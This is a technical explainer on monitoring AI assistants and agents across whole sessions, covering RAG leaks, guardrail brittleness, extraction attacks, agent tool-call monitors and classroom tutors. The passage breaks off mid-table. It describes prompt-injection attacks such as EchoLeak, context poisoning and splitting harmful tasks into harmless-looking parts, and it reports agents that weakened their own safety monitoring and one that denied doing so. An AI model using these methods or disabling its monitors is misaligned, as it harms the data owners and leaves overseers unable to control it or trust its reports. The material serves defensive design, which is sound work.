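| Retrieved passages | Do they contain hidden commands? | How sensitive are the source documents? |
| Answer | Does it break the content policy? | Which facts has the user now received? |

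The search usually fetches more than the answer uses. If a passage lists a whole team's holidays and the answer gives one date, the user has learned only that date. The monitor should therefore count the facts in the answer and use the passages only to look up how sensitive each fact is. This requires the software to record which passage supplied each fact.

### What permissions leave open

Microsoft states that its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows users only material they already have permission to view. That rule applies to each document separately and doesn't cover what the assistant produces by combining them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "aggregation inference" for cases where a user has permission to view every source, but nobody has decided whether they may see the combined result. The paper describes the problem as unsolved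 in general, partly because nobody can specify how a neural network will combine its sources. It cites an attack that splits business requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 company scenarios.

Employees could always compile a profile by opening the files themselves, but an assistant cuts the work from an afternoon to a few minutes. It also finds files the employee has forgotten. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out that people who change departments may keep access to their old team's documents without realising it, and Copilot will still use them.

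### Hostile text in a document

Anyone who can get text into the company's documents or mailboxes can get it into the model's prompt. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider, without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several defences in sequence, including Microsoft's classifier for injected commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. Criminals have since hidden instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside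 Phishing Emails*.

EchoLeak did not need a long conversation, so checks on incoming text and outgoing data are the right defence against it. A session-level monitor becomes relevant when hostile text stays in the conversation and causes context poisoning. For example, if the assistant keeps retrieved passages in its history, a planted rule that allows sharing home addresses is still there when the user asks for one five turns later. Dropping the passages after each answer helps only partly, because the assistant may already have repeated the rule in a reply. When a check finds a hostile passage, the software should therefore remove both the passage and the replies that relied on it.

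### How harmless passages change a guardrail's verdict

Retrieved text can weaken a guardrail even when nobody has tampered with the text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models with Llama Guard's instructions. Each model judged every query first alone, then with five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had returned for it. Because the passages were harmless and the queries were the same, the verdicts should not have changed.

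On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. Of these changes, 72% turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts changing, about 90% of them for the worse. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, it would newly miss about 216 and newly catch about 24.

To test the output check, She and colleagues collected 54,179 replies from eight language models. Five guard models judged each reply twice, once with only the question and once with the question and its passages. The two verdicts differed in 8.4% of cases. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand, 30 per guard model, and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. The share was 80% for Llama Guard 4 but only 33% for Llama Guard 3, where the passages corrected more errors than they caused. A guard model's stability on questions also did not reliably predict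 its stability on replies. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable of the five on questions but the least stable on replies.

A single passage caused most of the effect. For the smaller gpt-oss model, 12.4% of output verdicts changed with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Randomly chosen passages and passages from a different kind of search also changed verdicts.

The passages seem to make any question look safer. In a repeat of the test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, the passages changed about 14% of the input verdicts. Only a third of those changes added false alarms, and the rest removed them.

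Two simple remedies did little to stop retrieved text from changing the models' verdicts. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered the rate of changed verdicts by about half a percentage point on questions and 1.5 points on replies. When the smaller one reasoned for longer, it often reached its output limit and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. A prompt telling the models to ignore retrieved text reduced the changes for three of the five models on questions and for all five on replies. But on questions, the remaining changes were more often for the worse in four of the five models.

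### Judging the bare question

The guardrail should therefore check the user's question without the passages, but it should still receive the earlier messages. With Bedrock Guardrails, for example, the developer has to mark the text to check. A separate check can search the passages for hidden commands.

An operator could also run the guardrail both ways and block the message if either verdict is "unsafe". Based on the study's averages, this would catch roughly 30 more of every 1,000 harmful queries than checking the bare question alone, but would also block about 45 more of every 1,000 harmless queries that sound dangerous. Most companies get far more harmless questions than harmful ones, so checking only the bare question is the better default.

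Confidentiality needs a different check, one that uses the source documents and their labels, because whether an answer reveals a secret depends on where the information came from.

The same errors can affect CRA-Net's session score, because the guardrail's score is one of its inputs. Nearly every turn in a RAG assistant comes with passages, so the errors would mostly push the session score in the same direction instead of averaging out over a long session. She and colleagues recorded verdicts rather than scores, so the size of the shift is unknown. Giving the monitor the guardrail's score for the question without the passages is safer.

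The study used Wikipedia articles, which differ from staff records, and its queries were openly harmful rather than part of a gradual attack. A company can repeat the test without labelling anything by running the same messages with and without passages from its own documents and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Document labels as sensitivity weights

Mishra and colleagues sketch three ways to adapt their monitor to RAG, all of which still need testing. One takes the sensitivity weights in the disclosure record from labels the company already puts on its documents. A fact about a person gets a higher weight if it comes from a document marked "confidential", so the score for disclosures about that person rises earlier.

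This saves the operator from inventing weights, but it doesn't fit the formula well, because the score divides the weight of the disclosed facts by the maximum weight for that person. Suppose the assistant discloses three of a person's six listed attributes. If all six come from confidential documents, at 0.20 each, the score is 0.60/1.20. If all six come from public documents, at 0.05 each, it is 0.15/0.30. Both equal one half, so the labels make no difference.

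The operator can avoid this by using the same maximum for everyone, for instance 2.10, which is six attributes at the highest weight of 0.35. With coverage squared as before, three confidential facts then score 0.071 and three public ones 0.018. These scores are lower than under the original formula, so the operator also has to lower the warning level.

Labels also apply to whole documents. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) gives the example of a personnel file that contains both office addresses and performance reports. If the file has only one label, the monitor gives an office address the same weight as a poor appraisal. A missing label causes a worse error. If someone saves a salary list without one, the monitor treats every salary in it as harmless in every session that uses the list.

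Even a correct label helps only if the software enforces it. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a fault discovered in January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential despite rules meant to prevent this. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes the correct behaviour after the fix, when Copilot reported that it had found a relevant email but could not disclose the contents because of its label. Some gaps are deliberate, since a label can exclude a file from Copilot in certain Office apps but leave it available in Teams, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. A monitor that reads labels directly from the document store, rather than through the assistant, could detect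 when a confidential source appears in an answer.

### A drift anchor that follows the search

The second adaptation changes how the monitor measures drift. Mishra and colleagues suggest comparing the conversation with the passages the assistant has recently retrieved instead of with the user's opening request. The software averages the embeddings of all passages from the last k turns into a single point, cₜ, and computes

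drift(t) = 1 − cos(cₜ, eₜ),

where eₜ is the embedding of the conversation summary, as before.

This can show when an answer has little to do with the documents, which may mean the model is making things up. It is much less suitable for detecting a user who moves out of scope, because the search fetches passages on whatever he asks about, so the anchor changes with his questions.

As a simplified example, suppose the subject of the conversation shifts by 20 degrees at each turn, the passages always match the current subject, and k is 3. By the fifth turn, the conversation is 80 degrees from its opening, so the original drift signal is 1 − cos 80°, or 0.83. The average of the last three sets of passages is only 20 degrees behind, which gives a drift of 0.06 however far the conversation moves from its opening.

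When the search returns a planted document containing hostile text, that document becomes part of the average, so a reply that follows its instructions looks close to the retrieved material.

To enforce a scope, an operator needs a reference point that the user can't change, such as a description of the assistant's purpose or the document collections that the user's job requires. The retrieval-based measure can run alongside it to check answer quality.

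### Narrowing the search as the score rises

In the third adaptation, a rising session score restricts the search to less sensitive collections or triggers a stronger login for sensitive ones. Narrowing the search is more useful because a user flagged by mistake can still get help with everything else.

Narrowing works only if the assistant tells the user that it has left something out. If the current sick pay rules are in a restricted folder, a manager who asks about them may get an answer from an old public leaflet and make a bad decision without knowing why. Narrowing also doesn't affect passages already in the conversation history, so the software has to remove those too. It relies on the labels, so it won't stop someone building a profile entirely from documents marked "internal".

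A stronger login helps only against a stolen account or an unlocked laptop.

### The same eight questions from two people

An employee on the design team will soon return from long leave. Someone asks the company's HR assistant the following questions. All staff can open every source. The last column counts sensitive facts about her: that she is on long leave, her return date, hours, pay range and desk.

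| Turn | Question | Source | Sensitive facts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does a phased return after long leave work? | Leave policy | 0 |
| 2 | Who on the design team is on long leave? | Team calendar | 1 |
| 3 | When is she due back? | Team calendar | 2 |
| 4 | What hours will she work at first? | Rota | 3 |
| 5 | What grade is she? | Organisation chart | 3 |
| 6 | What does that grade pay? | Pay bands | 4 |
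| 7 | Does long leave reduce the annual bonus? | Bonus policy | 4 |
| 8 | Which desk has she booked? | Desk bookings | 5 |

Her manager might ask all eight questions to prepare for her return. A curious colleague might ask the same questions and learn roughly what she earns, when she will be in the building and where to find her, and perhaps guess that she has been ill. The two transcripts are identical, so any detector that reads only the text must give them the same score.

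Changing the threshold can't separate managers from curious colleagues. Suppose 400 managers and 10 curious colleagues have sessions like this in a year, and the monitor alerts at the third sensitive fact. It catches all 10 colleagues, but only 10 of 410 alerts, or 2.4%, are correct. Now suppose the software checks the reporting line before it raises an alert and clears 380 of the 400 managers. That leaves 30 alerts, a third of them correct, with no change to the detector.

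The lookup should use the current reporting line in the HR system, because a former manager may still have the old permissions. It also has to allow for other roles, such as the person who plans the rota, who needs the return date and the hours but has no reason to ask about pay. The policy should therefore list the facts each role needs, so that the assistant can answer the rota planner's third and fourth questions and query the sixth.

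A manager with the right role could still have an improper purpose, such as gathering material to push the employee out. An open return-to-work case in the HR system is better evidence of a proper purpose than anything the manager types into the chat. If there is no open case, the assistant can ask for a reason and record it. Recording reasons is also a way of monitoring the manager, so employee-monitoring rules may limit what the company can keep.

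### Filtering at the search step

The company could prevent much of this without scoring conversations, by letting only the design team and its managers open the rota and the desk bookings. A colleague from another department would then get no answer to the fourth and eighth questions, however he phrased them.

Search systems can enforce such limits before the model receives any text. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a service that stores permissions in its index along with the documents. When a user asks a question, the service checks the user's identity, groups and roles, and returns only the results that the user is allowed to see. The model never receives the other passages, so it can't leak them even if someone gets it to ignore its safety rules.

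The filter depends on complete and current permissions. For SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per file, and Microsoft warns that the service might not enforce entries beyond that limit. Sharing a file with a few groups is therefore safer than sharing it with a very long list of individuals.

Fazlija and colleagues argue that the model should apply access rules itself, because a filter on whole documents blocks too much or exposes too much when a file mixes public and private facts. They present this as an addition to access controls, not a substitute. Their test uses an invented company and gives a model the record that the user asked about, five other employees' records and the rules on who may see what. It counts leaks separately from wrongful refusals, because a model could avoid every leak by refusing every request. Models made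 both kinds of error even though the records were neat tables.

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes models trained to answer or refuse according to the user's role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules interacted. A rule that software can check exactly doesn't need a language model, though newer models may well do better than GPT-4.1 did. If a file mixes public and private sections, the company can split them into separate documents before indexing.

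Filtering can't help when the user has a good reason to see each source. A colleague on the design team needs the rota and the calendar for his own work, so his eight questions still pass. The session-level monitor should focus on cases like his.

### How well defences stop gradual extraction

An attacker may also want the document collection itself rather than one person's details. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks that send many queries, with each query designed to reach documents that earlier ones had missed. The collections included company emails and medical questions. Five of the attacks tell the model to repeat the retrieved text. The sixth, IKEA, asks ordinary-sounding questions and collects the answers.

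A language model that screened queries for signs of extraction blocked most of the five attacks but did not work against IKEA, whose questions look harmless. An instruction not to reveal private text had the same weakness. The best protection came from a similarity threshold, which discards search results that don't match the query closely enough. For four of the attacks, the table shows the number of different target documents reached as a percentage of all search results returned.

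| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA (optimised for variety) | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak (explores around earlier finds) | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA (ordinary questions) | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold works against strange queries because they match the documents poorly, but IKEA's questions match them well. IKEA's percentage rises because the threshold also removes irrelevant results from the total, so the rise doesn't mean that IKEA obtained more documents. A much stricter threshold stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also kept the search from finding many documents that honest users needed.

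Other defences are designed to detect copying. *LeakDojo* (2026) describes one that classifies the user's intent and then blocks an answer that overlaps too much with the source, measured by the longest sequence of words they share. A ten-word answer copied from a 300-word passage comes entirely from the source but covers only 3% of it, so the combined overlap score is about 0.06. An answer giving a person's return date would easily pass. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) plants marker text in retrieved documents to reveal when someone is extracting them. The method cut extraction substantially and slowed the system only a little, but it is meant only to prevent large-scale reconstruction, and the paper offers no guarantee that an individual fact is protected.

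To detect an attack like IKEA, a session-level monitor could count how many different records a user has received. Qi and colleagues did not test this. Any limit on that number would have to depend on the user's role, because an HR officer may legitimately open dozens of files in a morning.

How much conversation history an assistant keeps can matter as much for privacy as its document search. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) ran ten-turn conversations with three older language models whose training data included real company emails. They counted the email addresses and phone numbers that the models reproduced from training, excluding any already in the prompt. With retrieval switched on, keeping the full history led to 3.6 to 4.9 times as many disclosures as clearing it after every turn. Keeping only the previous turn led to about as many disclosures as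 keeping the full history.

The leaked addresses and numbers were memorised training data and appeared in none of the searched documents, so the figures don't measure how much an assistant would leak from its own document store. They apply most directly to a company that has trained a model on its internal email. But they show that testing with single questions can badly underestimate leakage. Before launch, testers should run whole conversations with the same history setting that employees will use.

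## Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as databases, files, email or code. Suppose a sales employee asks the company's agent which customers are likely to cancel, and tells it to send a summary to an outside consultant. The agent reads the customer records, writes the summary and emails it. Each call passes its permission check because the employee has access to the records, the agent may write files, and sales staff email outsiders every day. But together the calls send confidential data out of the company without anyone's approval.

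A filter can block a chatbot's harmful reply, but an agent that uses tools can do harm before it writes a reply. By the time a filter checks the harmless sentence "I have sent the summary," the email has already gone out. Liu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can return a correct, harmless answer after opening resources it had no right to use.

One user message can also trigger hundreds of tool calls, so false alarms add up much faster than in a chat. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of calls and its errors are independent, it interrupts 63% of tasks with 200 calls. A monitor that updates once per turn scores all 200 calls only after the agent has made them, so a monitor for agents has to update at every call.

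According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the agent services of the large cloud providers can restrict which tools an agent uses, but they don't assess whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read and written. Some guardrails made for agents deliberately omit this check too. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, describes a guard model that checks one user message or one reply at a time and excludes any risk that can't be detected without more context. It covers 8 of the 17 threats to agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

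### Tool calls as session events

For an agent, the session record is a list of events, one for each call. The monitor should note:

- the tables and fields that the agent read, the number of records and their sensitivity labels;
- the files that it wrote or deleted, and the sources that went into them;
- the destinations that it contacted, such as email addresses, websites and shared folders;
- the permissions that it used, and any calls that the system refused;
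- the cost so far, in money, computing time or number of calls.

Much of this is easier to collect than the facts in a chat reply. A database call specifies its table, so the software doesn't have to work out from a sentence whether "8:30" is someone's arrival time. Free-form code is the main exception. A script can open a dozen files in one call, so the monitor also needs file system and network logs.

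The trend signal also has to change. In a chat, S₃ measures whether refusals are becoming rarer, but an agent may reach a harmful result without ever refusing anything. Access to increasingly sensitive data is a better sign. An operator could rate each call from 0 for public data to 3 for restricted data and fit a line to the last six ratings, as S₃ does with refusals. Ratings of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 give a slope of 0.6 per call.

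This slope has the same weakness as S₃, because it returns to zero once every call reaches level 3. It also rises in ordinary work, which often starts with a broad search and ends with one confidential file. A running list of the permissions and data sources used so far is more reliable, since it can't shrink. The monitor can compare that list with what similar tasks usually need. For example, a summary of likely cancellations requires the customer table and perhaps the complaints, so payroll data would stand out no matter when the agent accessed it.

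Mishra and colleagues offer agents only as an illustrative setting for their monitor. The evidence on tool calls comes from other projects.

### How NEXUS checks a plan

The monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks what an agent plans to do before the agent acts. The agent first produces a structured plan that lists its tool calls in order. Each entry gives the tool, its arguments (such as a table name or an email address), the permissions it needs, its side effects and its estimated cost. It also marks whether the step is irreversible and whether it involves sensitive data.

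Nine fixed rules check for missing permissions, irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, network access, exceeded budgets, suspicious patterns, insecure settings, wildcards that cover many files at once, and privileged actions driven by untrusted text. Every violation has a severity from low to critical. A separate inspector searches the arguments for passwords, sensitive paths and fields, and suspicious web addresses.

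NEXUS also computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from nine features of the plan, such as its length, its cost and whether it deletes anything. Hossain and colleagues calibrated the score, which means that about 70% of plans with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be unsafe. The software then goes down this list and applies the first row that fits:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
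| One critical violation and a risk score of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical violation and a lower risk score | Ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity violation | Ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity violation | Return the plan to the agent for revision |
| None of these, but a risk score of at least 0.70 | Ask the user to confirm |
| Anything else | Allow |

Revision is appropriate when a plan's only problem is that it is too broad. The agent can replace "all files in this folder" with the one file it needs, without involving the user.

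On 128 test plans, the rules alone distinguished safe from unsafe plans as well as the full system did. The risk score improved only the choice of response. It correctly moved 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", which raised the share of plans with the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%.

The value of the argument inspector is less clear. Hossain and colleagues report that it raised the F1 score for sensitive data access from 0.273 to 1.000, but that adding it to the rules left the overall detection rate at 94.2%. Both results can't be true of the same plans, because extra detections in one category would raise the overall rate. The training, validation and test sets must also overlap, because they contain 491 plans in total and the whole benchmark has only 428.

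A harder test used 200 plans written without the vocabulary of the rules. Of the 35 plans that NEXUS should have allowed, it questioned 13 and blocked 3, a false-alarm rate of 46%. It didn't choose "revise" for any of the 40 plans that needed revision, and let 15 of them run unchanged. GPT-4o was better at finding unsafe plans, but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS.

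### The customer summary with and without memory

Hossain and colleagues add a session memory that records the sensitive entities exposed so far, the permissions accumulated, the number of repeated unsafe attempts and the total cost. The customer summary has the same structure as one of their test sessions, in which an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and sends the contents to an outside web address.

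| Call | Check on this call alone | What session memory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read 40 customer records | Allow: the employee has access | The session now holds confidential customer data |
| Write a one-page summary | Allow: it is an ordinary file in his own folder | The file comes from customer data |
| Email the file to an outside address | Allow: sales staff email outsiders every day | Confidential data is about to leave, so ask first |

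A guardrail that checks each call separately could stop the third call only by requiring confirmation for every outside email. The sales team would soon learn to click "yes" without reading. With session memory, the system can require confirmation only for emails sent after the agent has read confidential material.

Asking the employee to confirm the address can catch one supplied by hostile text in a customer's complaint, because he may notice that he doesn't recognise it. It won't stop an employee who is leaking the list himself, so approval to send confidential data should come from someone else, such as the manager responsible for the customer records.

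Hossain and colleagues tested the memory on 120 sessions that they wrote themselves. In 95 of them, one critical step completes a harmful sequence.

| Type of session | Sessions | Critical steps caught without memory | Critical steps caught with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read in one step and sent out in another | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Growing privileges | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Gradual access to sensitive data | 20 | 0 | 20 |
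| Repeated unsafe attempts | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The contrast is so sharp partly because of how the sessions were designed. No critical step contains the whole harmful pattern, and the types of session closely match what the memory records. A catch also counts only if it happens at the critical step, so in one session with repeated attempts, the version without memory got no credit for blocking three deletions before it missed the fourth step. The result shows that the memory works on the patterns it was built for, but it doesn't show how often those patterns occur in real use or how many others the memory would miss.

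The remaining 25 sessions were harmless and none raised a false alarm, but 25 sessions are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in 25 harmless sessions is (1 − p)²⁵. This chance is still 5% at p = 11.3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless agent sessions a day could get more than 100 false alarms daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 harmless sessions in a row without an alarm.

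### How far a confidential read should restrict the agent

The published rule for data leaving the company triggers when an exposed entity coincides with a step that sends something, but implementers have to decide what "coincides" means. If the rule requires the email to contain a customer's name, it misses a summary that mentions "our largest client in Leeds". If it covers any email sent after the agent reads confidential data, it flags a lunch order to a caterer.

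Other designs use the broad version and enforce it earlier. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that reads a confidential document cannot send anything outside for the rest of the session. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) also describes a session record whose sensitivity can only rise. Before the agent reads a document, the system checks whether the document must stay inside the company and whether the agent's chain of tools includes one that sends data outside. If both are true, the system revokes the session. In the customer summary example, this check would stop the agent at the first call.

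These rules are hard to evade by rewording the data because they don't depend on its wording. But an agent that handles both customer records and email would be unable to send outside email after its first lookup of the day. Starting a new session for each task would fix that but create a new gap. If the agent saves a summary of customer records to a file on Monday and emails the file on Tuesday, the rules wouldn't block the email, because Tuesday's session contains no confidential read.

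The label therefore has to stay with both the file and the session. An operator can make the rule less disruptive by holding the email for approval instead of blocking it, and by exempting recipients the company has cleared to receive that kind of data.

### When harmful and harmless tasks use the same tools

NEXUS has an F1 score of only 0.591 on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs 176 harmful tasks with 176 harmless ones that often use the same tools. The published precision and detection rate imply that NEXUS flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and 120 of the harmless ones. Flagging every task would have given a higher F1 score, 0.667.

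Hossain and colleagues expected NEXUS to perform poorly because they gave it the tools for each task but not the user's request. A monitor given only the tools cannot distinguish recruitment from harassment when both involve searching for a person and then writing to them.

*ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that reads the request, the history and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. This helps when the purpose is clear from the request. The sales employee's purpose isn't, since "send it to our consultant" could be written whether or not the consultant exists. In that case, checking the company's list of suppliers is more useful than a better guard model.

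### Guard models on tool-call sequences

An obvious shortcut is to run an existing guard model over the agent's log. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *TraceSafe*. They collected correct runs of multi-step tasks from five models. Software then inserted one fault into each run, such as a command hidden in a tool's output or a secret key passed to a weather service, and cut the run off at that step. The benchmark has 90 runs for each of 12 types of fault.

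The researchers tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guardrails. The table shows the mean detection rate over the 12 types. (In many of the tests, the paper's own overall figure also averages in the harmless runs, so it differs from the one here.)

| Model | Question | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | Safe or unsafe? | 14% | 2% |
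| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Safe or unsafe? | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Safe or unsafe? | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Safe or unsafe? | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Harmless, or which of four kinds of fault? | 83% | 16% |

The specialised guard models let almost everything pass, while the general models flagged almost everything. Asking Qwen3 to name the kind of fault cut its false alarm rate from 86% to 16%, and it put 83% of the faulty runs in the right category. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and harmless runs, was 83.6%, the best in the study. The same change did not help every model, and GPT-5 mini put only about 10% of the faulty runs in the right category.

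The guard models failed partly because several of the faults are software errors, such as a tool description that no longer states the currency, which content filters aren't designed to detect. But Llama Guard 3 also caught only 2% to 3% of the hidden commands. It did catch every run in which the agent passed a user's personal data to a tool that didn't need it.

Across models, success on this test had a correlation of about 0.8 with skill at reading structured data and close to zero with resistance to jailbreaks. An operator should therefore choose a guard model by testing it on logs from the company's own tools, not by its score on chat safety. Accuracy was higher on runs with 15 or more steps than on runs with 5.

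*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes guard models trained to judge an agent's whole run. The training data came from a set of more than 100,000 generated runs. The test, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs averaging nine turns, and its tools don't appear in the training data.

| Model | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.8% | 0% |
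| Llama Guard 4 | 16.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 17.6% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 95.6% | 10% |

So a small model with the right training can match a much larger general one. The older guard models often miss an unsafe step in the middle of a run that ends harmlessly. AgentDoG has an advantage here, though, because the same process generated its training data and the test. On another benchmark, ASSE-Safety, the same version caught 77.3% of the unsafe runs.

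Neither test measures accumulated risk directly. TraceSafe inserts a single fault, and AgentDoG counts a run as unsafe if any step is unsafe. The customer summary fits that definition only if the annotator considers the earlier read when judging the email. *ATBench* (2026) also has no labels for individual steps, so a high score doesn't show that a monitor would flag the problem before the email is sent.

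### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divided 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six subtasks each. It showed each subtask alone to three guard models, as a per-message filter would see it, to check that it looked harmless.

*SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety system for agents that do scientific work. The system carries a risk record from one stage to the next and checks whole sequences of tool calls. It caught 78.8% of the harmful sequences that single-step monitors had missed. Chat monitors still lack a measurement like this, which counts only what the first layer missed.

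*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a split task often causes smaller harms, such as gaining access to passwords, several steps before the main one. A monitor that records these smaller harms may be able to intervene early, even if it never identifies the final goal.

Attackers can also split a task across several accounts, so that no session contains all of it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this case. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and software groups similar requests from different users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic, this caught cyberattacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor did, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests.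 The advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased.

Linking sessions is simpler inside a company because employees usually have one account each. Monitors more often miss connections between steps of a single task, because an agent may hand parts of its work to other agents, each with its own short history. If one agent reads the customer records and another sends the email, neither history contains both steps. The monitor should link all their calls to the request that started the work. Linking different employees' sessions widens surveillance of staff, so it needs a specific reason.

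### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

The monitor has to sit between the agent and its tools so that it can check every call before the call takes effect. It should record the calls it receives rather than the agent's plan, because the agent may change course after an unexpected result. The labels "sensitive" and "irreversible" should come from the operator's own register of tools, because a mistaken or manipulated agent can label a confidential table as harmless.

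A slower model can review the run in parallel, as long as nobody relies on it to stop an action in time. OpenAI offers such a service, which reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while it works and can stop the conversation. OpenAI's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the service can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. It makes sense to run fast rules before every call and have a person or a stronger model approve calls that send, delete or pay for something.

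The agent must not be able to change the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during coding tasks. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One of the agents later denied having done so. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* adds that the company had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight.

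An operator can protect the session record without knowing whether an agent misread an instruction or wants to avoid oversight, since either agent can do the same damage if its account has the same rights. The agent's account should therefore have no right to edit the record, the rules, the thresholds or the alerts. Only the monitor should write to the record, and changes to the rules should need approval from a person who isn't supervising the agent's task.

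The operator should not rely on the agent to report whether monitoring is on. A separate system can compare the tools' logs with the monitor's record and report any call that appears in only one of them. If the monitor stops responding, the agent can keep reading public material, but it should not send, delete or pay for anything until the monitor responds again.

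## Classroom tutors

A school's homework tutor can let a student down over a whole conversation in two ways. The tutor can move from hints to finished answers without any single reply breaking a content rule. The student can also show signs of distress, a few words at a time between homework questions, without anyone noticing. Both problems build up slowly but otherwise have little in common, so they need separate monitors.

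| | Too much help | Distress or risk |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Solution steps the tutor gave before the student tried them | Worrying remarks and unusual patterns of use |
| How long to keep count | One problem | Several weeks, across sessions |
| Cost of a false alarm | One extra question from the tutor | An adult asks a child about something private |
| First response | Ask for an attempt | Point the student to a person who can help |
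| Who hears about it | The class teacher, in a summary | The school's safeguarding (child protection) lead |

If a single score covered both reliance on help and signs of distress, a student who asked for a lot of help and made one gloomy joke could set off a safeguarding alert, while a distressed student who did all the work alone could stay below the threshold.

### Measuring help against the assignment

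Mishra and colleagues mention education only as an illustrative setting for their monitor. Their drift signal is of little use in a classroom tutor, because a student who asks for answers from the start never drifts, and a finished solution is on topic.

It is better to measure drift from the help that the teacher allows for the assignment, because the student can't change that from the chat. To make the comparison, the software gives each reply a help level:

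1. Concept: the reply explains an idea, such as what an equation is.
2. Hint: it suggests what to do but leaves the student to do it.
3. Worked step: it carries out one step of the solution.
4. Final answer: it states the result.

A reply can contain several kinds of help, so its help level should be the highest that applies. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of tutors' fairness to different students, lets one reply count as both guiding the student through a step and giving away the answer.

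Help levels alone would miss a tutor that works through every step and stops just before the result. The software therefore also needs a list of the solution's steps, with a note of which ones the tutor supplied before the student had tried them. This works much like the record of facts disclosed about the contractor. If the solution has n steps, the teacher lets the tutor supply a of them without an attempt, and the tutor has supplied E(t) in this way by turn t, then

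D(t) = max(0, E(t) − a) / (n − a).

The score stays at 0 while the tutor keeps to the teacher's limit, and it reaches 1 when the tutor has supplied every step.

### Six reasonable questions

A student has to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8. The solution has n = 4 steps: expand the bracket, subtract 3x, add 10 and divide by 2, which gives x = 9. The teacher allows hints and a = 1 worked step.

| Turn | Student's question | Tutor's reply | Help level | Steps supplied | D |
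|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does "solve" mean? | Find the number that makes both sides equal. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
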